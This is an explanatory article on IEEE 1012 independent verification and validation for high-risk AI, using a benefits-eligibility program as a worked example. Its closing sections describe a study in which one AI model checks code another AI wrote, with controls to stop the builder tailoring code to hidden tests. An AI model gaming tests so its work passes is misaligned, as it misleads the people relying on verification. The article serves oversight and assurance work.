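# Independent Verification and Validation of High-Risk AI under IEEE 1012, and Audit after Deployment

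## What do verification, validation and audit mean?

IEEE 1012 is an engineering standard for verification, which checks that a system, a program or a piece of hardware meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that it suits the use its buyers intend. IEEE-USA, the American policy arm of the engineers' association IEEE, has recommended since 2020 that an independent party check high-risk AI systems under the standard before deployment, that auditors audit them repeatedly afterwards, and that government bodies publish the reports on their own systems.

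### A system that advises on benefits

Suppose a public agency wants to buy a system that advises its caseworkers whether an applicant is entitled to benefits. *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology* (Matthews, Hedin and Canellas; IEEE-USA, 2022) uses this example. Matthews co-chaired IEEE-USA's committee on AI policy and Canellas had chaired it earlier, so the paper presents the views of advocates of the standard. According to the paper, before trusting the system the agency would need to know whether its makers designed it for this purpose, what definition of accuracy they used, how many errors are acceptable and who may bear them, whether the advice follows the law, and whether the staff have the skill to operate it.

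Verification means checking that a product conforms to its stated requirements, standards and practices. Validation means checking that it solves the right problem and meets its users' needs in the setting where they use it. A developer can succeed at one and fail at the other, as a simple income rule shows.

Suppose the agency's written requirements set a limit of $1,500 on an applicant's earnings in the last month, while the law behind the benefit counts average monthly earnings over the past year. The developer follows the requirements exactly. A checker runs the program on thousands of invented applicants, compares every answer with the written requirement and finds no mismatch, so the program passes verification. Then a farm worker applies at the end of the harvest, having earned $3,000 in each of four harvest months and $300 in each of the other eight. The average is $1,200, which is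 under the limit, but the program uses only the last month's $3,000 and advises refusal. It also advises paying a clerk who earned $2,500 a month until losing a job five weeks ago, although the law does not allow that payment. The program fails validation, and further testing against the same written requirement would never reveal these errors.

According to the 2004 edition of the standard (IEEE, 2005), solving the right problem includes modelling physical laws correctly, implementing business rules and using the proper assumptions about the system. The benefits program implements the wrong business rule, though one could equally well say that it makes a wrong assumption. A little notation makes this clearer.

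Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder*, borrow the notation from the software researchers Zave and Jackson for a paper on programs written by AI agents. Let R stand for what the people concerned need, S for the written specification, W for the assumptions about the environment, and P for the program. Correct development then requires two things:

P ⊨ S  and  S ∧ W ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ can be read as "guarantees" and ∧ as "and". The program must guarantee the specification, and the specification must guarantee the need if the assumptions are true. Verification against the specification examines only P ⊨ S, which holds for the benefits program. R is that the agency pays the people who are entitled to benefits by law. Comparing last month's earnings with the limit would achieve R if every applicant earned the same amount every month, so the fault may be an assumption missing from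 W. Sion and April conclude that verification alone cannot close the gap between R and S or between W and the world, because in both cases the doubt is whether S and W were the right things to check against. They rely on human approval for the specification and on evidence from the running system for the assumptions.

A validator could catch the error by taking past applications from the agency's files, having benefits lawyers decide them afresh under the statute, and comparing their decisions with the program's. Matthews and colleagues call this a local validation, a test of the system in the specific circumstances where people will use it. They distinguish it from a benchmark, which tests a system under generic conditions meant to resemble many such settings. The program might look nearly faultless in a city district with few seasonal workers, but it would not in a farming county. A validation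 result therefore applies to a particular place and use as well as to a product.

Since 1998, IEEE 1012 has covered software in its context, including its operators and users. If caseworkers at an agency treat an AI system's advice as a decision and stop reading the files, the system in use, which includes the caseworkers, differs from the one the developer demonstrated.

Under IEEE 1012, checking runs alongside development instead of happening only in a final test. Checkers examine the requirements themselves for correctness, completeness, consistency and testability. A checker who read the income requirement next to the statute could have objected before the developer wrote any code. An agency that buys a finished product no longer has the chance to object that early. The standard still applies to off-the-shelf products, but IEEE (1986) warned in the first edition that the documents a checker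 needs may not exist for software in use, in which case someone may have to write them after the fact.

### Independent checking and its neighbours

In independent verification and validation, a body separate from the developer in technical work, management and budget checks the system against both its written requirements and its intended use, during development and before release. Matthews and colleagues read this independence as also ruling out those who buy or operate the system, or use its outputs. The benefits agency would therefore have to pay an outside party, although Matthews and colleagues encourage it to do its own checking as well.

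Several other activities go by similar names or produce similar-looking paperwork.

A developer tests its own program while building it, against its own reading of the requirements. IEEE counts these tests as part of development, not as verification and validation, even where the techniques are the same. Sion and April explain that such tests are weak evidence because they can repeat the developer's mistakes. A developer who wrongly takes "income" to mean last month's earnings will write tests based on that meaning, and the program will pass them despite being wrong. Even a developer who reads the requirement correctly tests only the situations that came to mind. To see how much this matters, Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. An AI verifier that started without the builder's working context detected more of them than the builder's own tests did.

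In peer review, other scientists judge whether a manuscript deserves their field's attention before a journal publishes it. They do not have the system itself and are not asked whether it is reliable enough for a particular use. Matthews and colleagues take this point from a letter that IEEE-USA sent in 2021 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. A benefits agency would learn something about the method from a good article on predicting benefit entitlement, but much less about the product on sale.

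In certification, a certifying body attests on a given date, usually before sale, that a product, person or organisation meets a published set of criteria. The certificate's value depends on the criteria and on who signs it. Matthews and colleagues think developers who certify their own software have a clear conflict of interest.

Conformity assessment is a broader term, common in product law. It means that the developer or an outside body shows that a product meets the requirements of a law or standard, usually before the product reaches the market. Some laws let the developer do this internally, so a product can pass its conformity assessment without any independent party examining it.

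The last two activities, monitoring and post-deployment audit, take place while the system is in use. In monitoring, usually the developer or operator continuously collects data on the system and compares it with the performance they expect. In a post-deployment audit, outside examiners periodically check the system, its operators and its effects against its requirements, its purpose and the law. At the benefits agency, monitoring might show that the share of refusals has stayed level all year. That figure could be accurate and still not reveal the farm workers who were wrongly refused. An auditor who took a sample of refused applications and recalculated each income by the statute would find them.

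IEEE 1012 also applies after deployment. Under the 1986 edition, engineers already had to treat any modification of running software as new development and verify and validate it again. A change to the software triggers this work, whereas an audit takes place whether or not anything has changed.

### The bodies behind the standard

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes itself as the world's largest organisation of technology professionals, and IEEE-USA (2018) put its membership at more than 450,000. Its Standards Association publishes IEEE 1012. Volunteers in an IEEE Computer Society working group draft the text, a wider group of engineers votes on it, and the association's Standards Board approves it. The standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it binding. IEEE disclaims any duty to test or verify the information in its standards,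 so its name on the cover shows that engineers reached a consensus through an orderly procedure, not that IEEE has measured how well the standard works.

IEEE-USA speaks on public policy for IEEE's American members, nearly 150,000 people according to its *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and its AI policy committee drafts its positions on AI. The same statement includes a notice that these positions do not necessarily reflect the views of IEEE or its other units. The proposal to require independent checking of high-risk AI is therefore IEEE-USA's, and publishing the standard does not commit the whole of IEEE to it. Other units have sometimes joined IEEE-USA in calling for such checks. In July 2022, the Standards Association and the Computer Society signed a letter to NIST with IEEE-USA. The letter, quoted by Matthews and colleagues, called it "unacceptable" to leave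 systems that influence decisions with potentially catastrophic consequences without independent verification and validation. It was about digital forensics, particularly techniques used in criminal cases.

### Editions and uses

The standard is forty years old, and its idea of validation has since changed in a way that matters for the benefits example. The first edition (IEEE, 1986) set out what a software verification and validation plan had to contain, and the US government adopted it as a guideline for federal agencies the following year. That edition defined validation as evaluating software at the end of development "to ensure compliance with software requirements". By that definition, the income program would have passed validation too, unless some other requirement had mentioned the yearly average. Independence was optional. The plan had to include a minimum set of tasks only for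 "critical" software, meaning software whose failure could affect safety or cause large financial or social loss. A benefits system could well have met that description.

IEEE (1998) replaced the plan format with a description of the processes, and also required checkers to determine whether software meets its intended use and user needs. The income program fails under this definition. IEEE (2005) published the 2004 edition in June 2005. Its introduction calls the changes minor, and they include adding security analysis to the required tasks. The edition kept four integrity levels, which set how much checking a piece of software needs.

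By 2010 the engineers responsible for IEEE 1012 wanted it to cover more than software. Costello (2010), of NASA's independent verification and validation centre in West Virginia, explained that the standard had to fit new international standards for the life cycle of whole systems. The obstacles Costello listed to the revision already included "non-deterministic systems", which may respond differently to the same input. IEEE published the resulting edition in May 2012, and it covered systems and contained a chapter on hardware (IEEE, 2012). IEEE added hardware to the title only in the 2016 edition, which it approved in May 2016 and published in September 2017 (IEEE, 2017).

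IEEE approved the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, on 12 November 2024 (IEEE, 2024) and published it on 22 August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). It has 309 pages, up from 223 in the 2012 edition, and covers a system from acquisition to retirement. IEEE's catalogue lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the standard's keywords. IEEE-USA first made its recommendation in 2020, when the 2016 edition was in force, and Matthews and colleagues also cite the 2016 edition. NIST has begun work towards a separate standard for AI. Its *Outline* proposes a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and invites comment on everything from the general direction to missing sections.

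Matthews and colleagues point to the standard's use on the Department of Defense's nuclear weapons systems and on NASA's crewed spacecraft. Costello adds nuclear power plants, medical devices and homeland security. Failures in these fields can kill people, and the buyer or the regulator is strong enough to insist on the checking. Costello also notes that the standard sets requirements for verification and validation but doesn't tell engineers how to carry them out. A checker hired by the benefits agency would have a list of tasks to complete and criteria to meet, but would still have to choose the tests.

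## What does IEEE 1012 require at each level of risk?

IEEE 1012 bases the amount of work a checker must do on the integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4. The level rises with the harm an error could cause and the likelihood of the circumstances in which it would cause that harm. A project team divides the system into parts, rates the consequence and likelihood for each part, reads its level from a matrix, and carries out at least the minimum tasks for that level. IEEE set out this procedure in the 2004 edition.

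### Dividing the system into parts

A part can be a single requirement, a function, a component or a subsystem. The benefits program might have an income calculation, a link to employers' payroll records, a screen that shows the advice to caseworkers, and a page of monthly statistics for managers. An error in the income calculation can leave a family without support, while an error on the statistics page might only confuse a manager. A part may need no level if its failure would have no consequences for the system's intended operation.

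The system takes the highest level of any of its parts. A part that can influence a more critical part also takes the higher level, so the payroll link needs the same level as the income calculation it feeds. Under IEEE's rules, compilers and other tools that translate or generate code also take the level of the program they affect, since a faulty tool can add an error to a correct program.

Checkers call this work criticality analysis. They do it when the developer settles on a concept, and again for the requirements, the design, the code and every proposed modification, because a level can change. If the agency let the program send refusals without a caseworker's approval, the income calculation would probably need a higher level. Checkers may also suggest technical or procedural safeguards that would lower a level.

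According to IEEE, the buyer, the supplier, the developer and any independent authority, such as a regulator, should agree on the levels. The agency and its supplier both have reason to prefer a low level because it means less work and an earlier launch. Applicants have no part in the agreement unless a regulator represents them. The checkers must record the basis for each level in their reports, so anyone who obtains the reports can dispute it.

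### Rating consequence and likelihood

The 2004 edition defines four grades of consequence. A negligible consequence is a minor injury, a small effect on performance or an inconvenience to the operator. A marginal consequence is a severe injury or illness, a weakened secondary mission, or "some financial or social loss". Critical consequences include "major and permanent injury", partial loss of the mission and "major financial or social loss". Catastrophic consequences include "loss of human life", complete failure of the mission and "extensive financial or social loss". Matthews and colleagues quote the 2016 edition's definitions of critical and catastrophic, which have the same wording.

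Engineers would probably agree on whether an accident killed someone or caused a permanent injury, but they could easily disagree about social loss, because IEEE doesn't define the term or the differences between "some", "major" and "extensive" loss. This hardly matters for a spacecraft, but a benefits system does nearly all of its harm through financial and social loss, so its rating depends on the vaguest words in the scale.

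Likelihood also has four grades, which from most to least likely are reasonable, probable, occasional and infrequent. The team estimates how often the system will be in a state that contributes to an error, rather than how likely the program is to contain one, which nobody knows before the checking starts. For the income rule, the contributing state is an application from someone whose last month was unlike the rest of the year. IEEE assigns no numbers to the grades, but notes that some industries express them as probabilities.

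In the 2004 edition, the two ratings combine as follows.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Probable | 4 | 4 or 3 | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 |
| Occasional | 4 or 3 | 3 | 2 or 1 | 1 |
| Infrequent | 3 | 2 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the sixteen cells leave a choice of level. IEEE says the levels overlap because people may judge acceptable risk differently in different applications. A team chooses based on how people will use the system and the measures the team recommends for reducing the risk. Suppose a program controls the pressure in a chemical tank, and an error could occasionally have catastrophic results. A team might choose level 3 if the tank also has a mechanical relief valve that works without the software, and level 4 if it does not.

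When consequences are critical, the level is sensitive to the estimate of likelihood. A team that changes its estimate from occasional to infrequent can move from level 3 to level 1, where most of the analysis is no longer required.

The matrix also helps explain IEEE-USA's threshold for high risk. Matthews and colleagues describe a system as high-risk if catastrophic consequences are occasional or critical consequences are probable. The 2004 matrix allows level 4 for those two combinations and all higher-risk ones, but for none below them. A team may choose level 3 instead for either of the two, but IEEE-USA would still treat the system as high-risk.

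IEEE offers this matrix as guidance in an annex, so projects do not have to use it. The main text of the 2004 edition contains another example scheme, based on how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could mitigate it, regardless of likelihood. Level 4 is for grave consequences that cannot be mitigated, level 3 for serious consequences that can be at least partly mitigated, level 2 for minor consequences that can be fully mitigated, and level 1 for negligible consequences. A very rare disaster that nobody could mitigate would get level 4 under this scheme but level 3 under the matrix. A project may also write its own scheme if it maps its grades to the four levels and documents the mapping. A buyer therefore needs to know which scheme a supplier used in order to interpret a claim that a system is "level 3".

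### The tasks and what they produce

For each task, IEEE 1012 lists the inputs checkers need, the criteria they must apply and the documents they must produce. Most tasks end in a task report, and checkers write an anomaly report for every anomaly they detect. An anomaly is anything that departs from expectations based on previously verified work or the reference documents. Anomalies can be in documents, such as a wrong instruction in a user manual, as well as in the running software.

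The work starts with a plan that covers the schedule, staff, methods, integrity levels and procedure for resolving anomalies. If the agency is still inviting bids, checkers also assess whether the requirements in its tender match the users' needs, are achievable with the proposed technology, and can be tested.

Checkers evaluate the detailed software requirements once the developer has written them. Among other things, they verify that the requirements comply with regulations and business rules, so someone should compare the income rule with the statute at this stage. Checkers then evaluate the design against the requirements, and the code against the design.

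Traceability analysis traces links in both directions between each item in one document and its source in an earlier one. If a software requirement has no source, the developer may be building something nobody asked for. If a system requirement has no matching software requirement, the developer has left something out. Checkers must also judge whether each link is correct. A developer could link the rule limiting last month's earnings to a general requirement to follow benefits law, and the record would look complete even though the rule is wrong.

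Interface analysis covers the points where the software exchanges information with hardware, operators and other systems. If the payroll link supplies only the latest month of earnings, correcting the income rule will not be enough, because the law counts twelve months.

In hazard analysis, checkers identify what could cause harm, assess how severe and probable each hazard is, and propose mitigations. They then find the software requirements that contribute to each hazard and confirm that the software controls it. They update the analysis during design, coding, testing and installation to check for newly introduced hazards. Security analysis starts from the level of risk that the system's owner will accept. It covers the disclosure, alteration and withholding of information, and whether the owner can trace an action to the person who took it. Risk analysis is broader and includes management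 problems, such as a supplier's unrealistic schedule. It ends with recommendations for removing or reducing the risks.

Testing has four stages. Component tests check single units of code, and integration tests check several units together. System tests compare the complete system with its requirements, and acceptance tests help the buyer decide whether to accept it. Each stage needs a plan, a design, a set of cases, a written procedure and recorded results. At levels 3 and 4, the system test plan must also cover the user documentation and the system's performance under stress and at the limits of its data.

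The people managing the checks assess how each anomaly affects the system and decide whether the anomaly is critical. The checkers then write a final report with the status of every anomaly, an assessment of the software's overall quality, and recommendations. The buyer decides whether to accept the system. IEEE sets no maximum error rate or pass mark, so the project has to supply its own acceptance criteria. IEEE also warns that a project can carry out everything in the standard and still miss its objectives or cause loss of life.

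If the supplier of a finished product has no design documents or will not release them, IEEE suggests several alternatives, in order of preference:

1. Substitute other tasks, such as black-box testing, in which checkers compare outputs with inputs without seeing the code, or a review of the developer's own quality records.
2. Use other sources of information, such as the product's operating history and interviews with its users or developers.
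3. Reconstruct the missing documents by reverse engineering.
4. Build an independent prototype and compare its results with the product's.

Each technique has weaknesses. Black-box testing misses errors that do not show in the outputs, and a review of the developer's records is not fully independent. IEEE therefore advises checkers to combine techniques when they need high confidence. They must also set the risk level according to how the product is actually used. A spreadsheet tool whose errors caused only inconvenience in an accounts office could need level 3 or 4 once an agency used it to decide benefits.

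### How the work grows with the level

IEEE 1012 requires checkers to do some tasks at every level of risk and adds others as the level rises. The 2004 edition assigns the main technical tasks as follows.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality analysis; evaluation of requirements and design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traceability analysis, interface analysis and code evaluation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
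| Hazard, security and risk analysis | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Component tests | None | Check the developer's tests | Checkers run their own | Checkers run their own |
| Integration and system tests | Check the developer's tests | Check the developer's tests | Checkers run their own | Checkers run their own |
| Acceptance tests | None | Check the buyer's tests | Checkers run their own | Checkers run their own |
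| Analysis of how requirements divide among hardware, software and users | No | No | No | Yes |

The requirements increase most between level 2 and level 3. At level 2, checkers read the developer's test plans and use the developer's results to judge whether the software meets the acceptance criteria. At level 3, they must design and run tests themselves, and must also analyse hazards, security and risk. Level 2 requires none of these analyses, so if a team chooses it over level 3, no one has to look systematically for ways the system could hurt people.

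Level 4 adds little to the list for level 3. Checkers must also do the analysis in the last row of the table and verify that the contract fits the users' needs and includes procedures for changes and acceptance. The main difference is that they must work more thoroughly. IEEE divides this into greater intensity, which means examining more of the normal and abnormal conditions in which the system may operate, and greater rigour, which means using more formal techniques and keeping more formal records.

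IEEE illustrates this with hazard analysis. At level 4, checkers might consider failures in individual modules and document them formally. At level 3, they might consider only significant failures and record them informally during a design review. For the benefits program, checkers at level 3 might identify a wrong income figure as a hazard. At level 4, they might also find that a module for converting dates could assign a January payslip to the wrong year. IEEE requires effort in proportion to the level but gives no measure of effort, so two teams could do very different amounts of work at the same level. The level also influences how independent the checkers should be.

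### What continues after release

Once the system is in use, checkers at levels 2 to 4 must evaluate new constraints, such as a change in the operating environment or in what users need. At levels 3 and 4, they must also compare the operating procedures with the system's requirements and update the hazard, security and risk analyses. IEEE points out that the security analysis needs updating even if the software stays the same, because threats and technology change. Level 1 requires none of these tasks.

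When someone proposes a change to the software, checkers at every level revise their plan, reassess the integrity levels and repeat any earlier tasks the change affects. From level 2 upwards, they also evaluate the effects of anomalies that appear during operation. At levels 3 and 4, they also assess the software's migration to a new environment and its retirement, including data conversion and archiving, the effect on existing databases and notice to users. Archiving matters to a benefits agency because an applicant may appeal against a refusal after the agency has replaced the program that advised it.

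Validation after installation and performance monitoring are optional at every level. A level 4 system could therefore meet the minimum requirements without anyone regularly collecting data on its accuracy in use.

A claim of conformance may also cover only part of a system's life. A project that applies the standard only to development can claim conformance if it carries out the minimum tasks for development and states that limit. Buyers who see IEEE 1012 cited in a brochure need to ask which stages and which level the claim covers.

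### Rating a wrongful refusal

Suppose the agency is rating how likely the income calculation is to produce a wrong recommendation to refuse an application. "Probable" seems fair in a farming county, where workers apply after every harvest, but the agency might choose "occasional" in a city district with few seasonal workers.

The consequence is harder to rate. The agency could describe the same error in at least three ways.

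| Description of the loss | Consequence | Level if probable | Level if occasional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household misses several weeks of payments, which the agency later repays | Marginal | 3 or 2 | 2 or 1 |
| A household falls behind on its rent and loses its home | Critical | 4 or 3 | 3 |
| Hundreds of poor households lose support every year | Catastrophic | 4 | 4 or 3 |

The same fault in the same program can be rated anywhere from level 1 to level 4, partly because the definitions do not settle whether to count one refusal or all the refusals the fault produces. Counting them all seems more sensible, because a software error affects every similar applicant, unlike a single caseworker's slip. But a team that simply added up small losses would rate almost any error in a widely used system as catastrophic, and the scale would no longer separate serious systems from trivial ones.

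Matthews and colleagues argue for reading "extensive social loss" broadly, because existing inequalities may bias people's judgement of what counts as a loss. They give the example of software that assigns children to schools. The algorithm may be simple, but in a segregated district with unevenly funded schools, a child it sends to an under-resourced school suffers a loss that someone looking only at the algorithm would miss. On this view, the agency should consider that the wrongful refusals fall mainly on seasonal workers, who may have little to live on after the harvest. This is a good reason to look beyond the average applicant, but it does not define the boundary between major and extensive loss, so two raters who both accept the broad reading could still disagree.

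Take the middle description, with a critical consequence and a probable likelihood. The matrix allows level 4 or level 3, and the system meets IEEE-USA's definition of high-risk. The agency might argue for level 3 because a caseworker reviews each refusal and applicants can appeal. The following work would then be part of the minimum:

- Before the contract, checkers compare the requirements in the tender with the needs of applicants and caseworkers.
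- They evaluate the requirements, design and code, trace each requirement to its source and analyse the interfaces. An anomaly report on the income rule should come out of this work.
- They include wrongful refusal in the hazard analysis and propose a safeguard, for example that the program must refer anyone with uneven earnings to a caseworker.
- They analyse who could see or alter the earnings records, and what could go wrong in the project itself.
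- They run their own tests on invented applicants, including one whose average earnings are exactly $1,500, and acceptance tests in conditions like those of the agency's offices.
- At installation, they check local settings and confirm that the installed version is the one they examined.
- After the launch, they respond to changes in the law, evaluate the caseworkers' procedures and repeat the relevant tasks whenever the developer changes the program.

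If the agency chose the first description and then level 2, the standard would no longer require the hazard, security and risk analyses, the checkers' own tests, or the evaluation of operating procedures. But the agency might have rated the loss as marginal because it expected caseworkers and appeals to correct the errors. In that case, nobody would have to examine the procedures that had justified the lower level.

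Even at level 1, a careful checker with the statute at hand could find the fault in the income rule, because checkers evaluate the software requirements at every level. Faults that arise from how people use the system are easier to miss at levels 1 and 2, because the tasks most likely to reveal them start at level 3.

### What changed in the 2024 edition

IEEE authorised the project that led to the current edition in May 2018 and approved that edition more than six years later. The 2024 edition keeps the standard's basic structure. IEEE says its purposes include identifying the minimum tasks for a four-level scheme and defining the inputs and outputs of each task.

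The clearest change between the 2016 and 2024 editions is in how the standard groups processes. For the 2016 edition, IEEE listed seven groups, three of which dealt only with software implementation, support and reuse. The scope of the 2024 edition names four groups (agreement, organizational project-enabling, technical management and technical), none specific to software. For descriptions of the processes, IEEE refers to the 2023 international standard for system life cycles and the 2017 one for software life cycles. The 2024 edition is about fifty pages longer than the 2016 edition, which IEEE lists at 260 pages. IEEE has no amendments or corrections on record for the 2024 edition.

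The matrix and the division of tasks by level come from the 2004 edition. IEEE's contents list for the 2012 edition still includes a risk-based scheme in an annex for guidance. Matthews and colleagues base their definitions and high-risk threshold on the 2016 edition, and these agree with the 2004 matrix. The broad pattern has therefore probably survived, but individual cells and tasks may have changed, so a team rating a system today should take them from the 2024 text.

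IEEE's keywords for the 2024 edition include artificial intelligence, machine learning, "adaptive", software as a service and Agile, a style of development in short cycles. The keywords indicate that the edition touches on these subjects, but not what it requires. The abstract and statement of scope do not mention machine learning, so they do not show whether IEEE has added any task for learned models or whether checkers must apply the existing tasks, which may not suit these models equally well.

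## What makes verification independent?

A team can carry out every task in IEEE 1012 and still produce a weak result if the developer chose what the team tested, toned down its findings or depleted its budget. The standard therefore separates the verification team from the developer in technical work, management and funding. Matthews and colleagues quote the 2016 edition's wording on each kind of separation.

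### The three kinds of independence

Technical independence concerns people, ideas and tools. The checkers must not have helped develop the system, and they should form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. Matthews and colleagues explain that developers find it hard to imagine flaws in what they have built, so checkers should look for ways the system fails instead of trying to show that it works. Someone who had sat through the benefits supplier's meetings would be used to hearing "income" used to mean last month's earnings. An outsider who started from the statute would be more likely to ask which months count.

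The checkers should also use their own test and analysis tools. If they have to share the developer's, they must first test those tools for errors that could hide errors in the system. Suppose the supplier lends the checkers a program that generates fictional applicants, each with the same earnings every month. Last month's earnings then always equal the yearly average, so the wrong income rule passes every test. The checkers could discover this by looking for a fictional applicant whose earnings vary from month to month, such as a farm worker.

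Tools can also reject correct software. In Sion and April's experiment, the program that ran the tests called them without their arguments, so some sound tests failed on every piece of software, including the correct reference version. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid.

Managerial independence means that the checkers work for an organisation separate from both the developer and the programme's managers. The checkers choose which parts to test, which techniques to use, when to work and which problems to pursue. They must also be free to send their results to programme management "without any restrictions", so the developer cannot require prior approval. Without this independence, the supplier could have the checkers test the caseworkers' screen instead of the income calculation, or hold back an anomaly report until after the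 launch.

Financial independence means that an organisation independent of the developer controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, a developer running two months late could recover some of the cost by cancelling the last round of tests. The developer could still pay into a fund for checking, provided that somebody else decided how to spend it.

### Five ways to organise the checking

An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 describes five arrangements, which keep different amounts of each kind of independence.

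| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside organisation, separate from the developer in every respect | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified | An outside organisation that reports to the project's main contractor | Full | Partial | Full |
| Integrated | An outside organisation that works alongside the developers | Partial | Full | Full |
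| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably from outside the project | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working within the development process | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The modified form suits large projects in which the buyer hires one main contractor to run everything, including the checks. That contractor usually builds part of the system, so the checking team reports to a firm whose work it examines. The team still has its own staff and a separate budget.

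Integrated checkers comment on drafts as the developers produce them, so developers can fix faults early, when fixes take less work. But the checkers may gradually adopt the developers' view of the problem. Internal checkers already know the product, which saves time, but they share an employer with the people they check. Embedded staff mainly confirm that the developers follow the company's procedures. They don't set out to reassess the design or run their own tests, and IEEE does not call their work independent.

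The annex associates the classical form with integrity level 4 and the modified form with level 3. This is guidance, and a regulator or a contract usually makes a particular form compulsory. An agency that assigned the income calculation to level 3 could therefore justify letting its main contractor manage the verifiers. Matthews and colleagues read the 2016 edition more strictly, as requiring all three kinds of independence for every system above IEEE-USA's high-risk threshold, including some that a team could place at level 3.

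### Who may check, and who may pay

The passages that Matthews and colleagues quote separate the checkers from the developer and from programme management. Matthews and colleagues go further in their own reading and also exclude buyers, operators and users of the outputs. For software used in criminal proceedings, they exclude the developer, the police, the forensic laboratory and the prosecutor. A prosecutor who has built a case on the software's result has an interest in the software passing verification.

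These parties may still pay for the work. According to Matthews and colleagues, they can hire an independent party, or they can require the developer to "do IV&V" and then review the results themselves before buying. Since the developer cannot independently check its own system, it can meet this requirement only by hiring an outsider, who then depends on the developer for the fee.

Any paid checker has some reason to please the client. Financial independence stops a developer from cutting the verification budget partway through, but it doesn't remove the checker's hope of being hired again. Having the buyer pay the checker helps, because a buyer who has not yet signed a contract can use a bad report to negotiate. It helps less once the buying agency has announced a launch date and wants the system to pass.

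The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers changed the arrangement in four ways:

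- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the old arrangement often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

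The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Random assignment and a central fund would be fairly easy to copy for AI systems, but repeat measurements would be harder. An engineer can measure a chimney again in an afternoon, while repeating the validation of a benefits system might cost nearly as much as doing it the first time. Paying checkers for accuracy would also be difficult, because there is no agreed figure to compare their answers with.

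AI companies have begun to set their own conditions for independence. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Some US proposals envisage a licence that a regulator could withdraw, which would also give evaluators a reason not to be lenient.

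### Separate teams, shared mistakes

Even complete separation does not ensure that two teams will make different mistakes. Some engineers proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and choosing each answer by a vote among the versions. Estimates of the benefit usually assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

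Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

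Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own measured rate, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Versions from one university failed on the same inputs as versions from the other, although the programmers at the two universities had had no contact.

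In one of the shared errors, some students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but can give a different one with limited precision, because very small angles have almost identical cosines. Students could make this mistake independently because it was a natural shortcut on a difficult part of the problem.

Eckhardt and Lee had described the mathematics a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let θ(x) be the probability that a team's program fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

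E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the probability that both teams fail would be only (E[θ])². The variance, Var(θ), measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1% of benefit applications are hard and each team gets half of those wrong, while each gets one in a thousand of the rest wrong. Each team is then wrong on about 0.6% of applications. If their failures were independent, both would be wrong on about 36 applications in a million. In fact, both are wrong on about 2,500, nearly all of them hard cases.

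Knight and Leveson studied programmers rather than checkers, and their subjects were students working on one small problem. Still, a checker who has to work out the right answer faces the same hard cases as the developer, so the result probably carries over to some extent. A second team is still useful, because on most of the inputs that caused any failure, only one version failed, and comparing it with another version would have exposed the error. The students also worked from the same specification. A checker who starts from the statute instead of the supplier's requirements avoids at least that shared source of error.

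### AI checkers that resemble the builder

The problem may be worse when an AI model checks software that another copy of the same model wrote. The two copies share training data and tendencies, so they may misread a requirement in the same way. Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to this case. Technical independence means that the verifier does not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and perhaps uses a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's control program cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. Sion and April replace financial independence with independence of incentives, because a model rewarded when the software passes has the same incentive as the builder.

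They also keep the two roles apart during the work. The verifier writes its first tests from the specification before it sees the code. When a test fails, the builder receives an example of the failure but not the test, so it can't tailor the code to the tests. The verifier never repairs anything, because that would make it a second builder.

In Sion and April's experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the software, and its own tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults, averaged over five runs. A second copy of the model, working without the builder's conversation, detected 95.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 detected 85.1%, the same as the builder's tests, and did not outperform the second Claude on any single fault. Sion and April conclude that a fresh context strengthened the evidence more than a different model did. However, they compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been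 weaker at this task.

The builder's programs were correct in all fifteen runs, so the experiment could not show whether the two copies would share a misreading. The builder's tests were incomplete, which is a different weakness. In one service, a key prevents double payments, and the builder correctly tied that key to the user but never tested this. When Sion and April planted a fault there, the builder's tests missed it.

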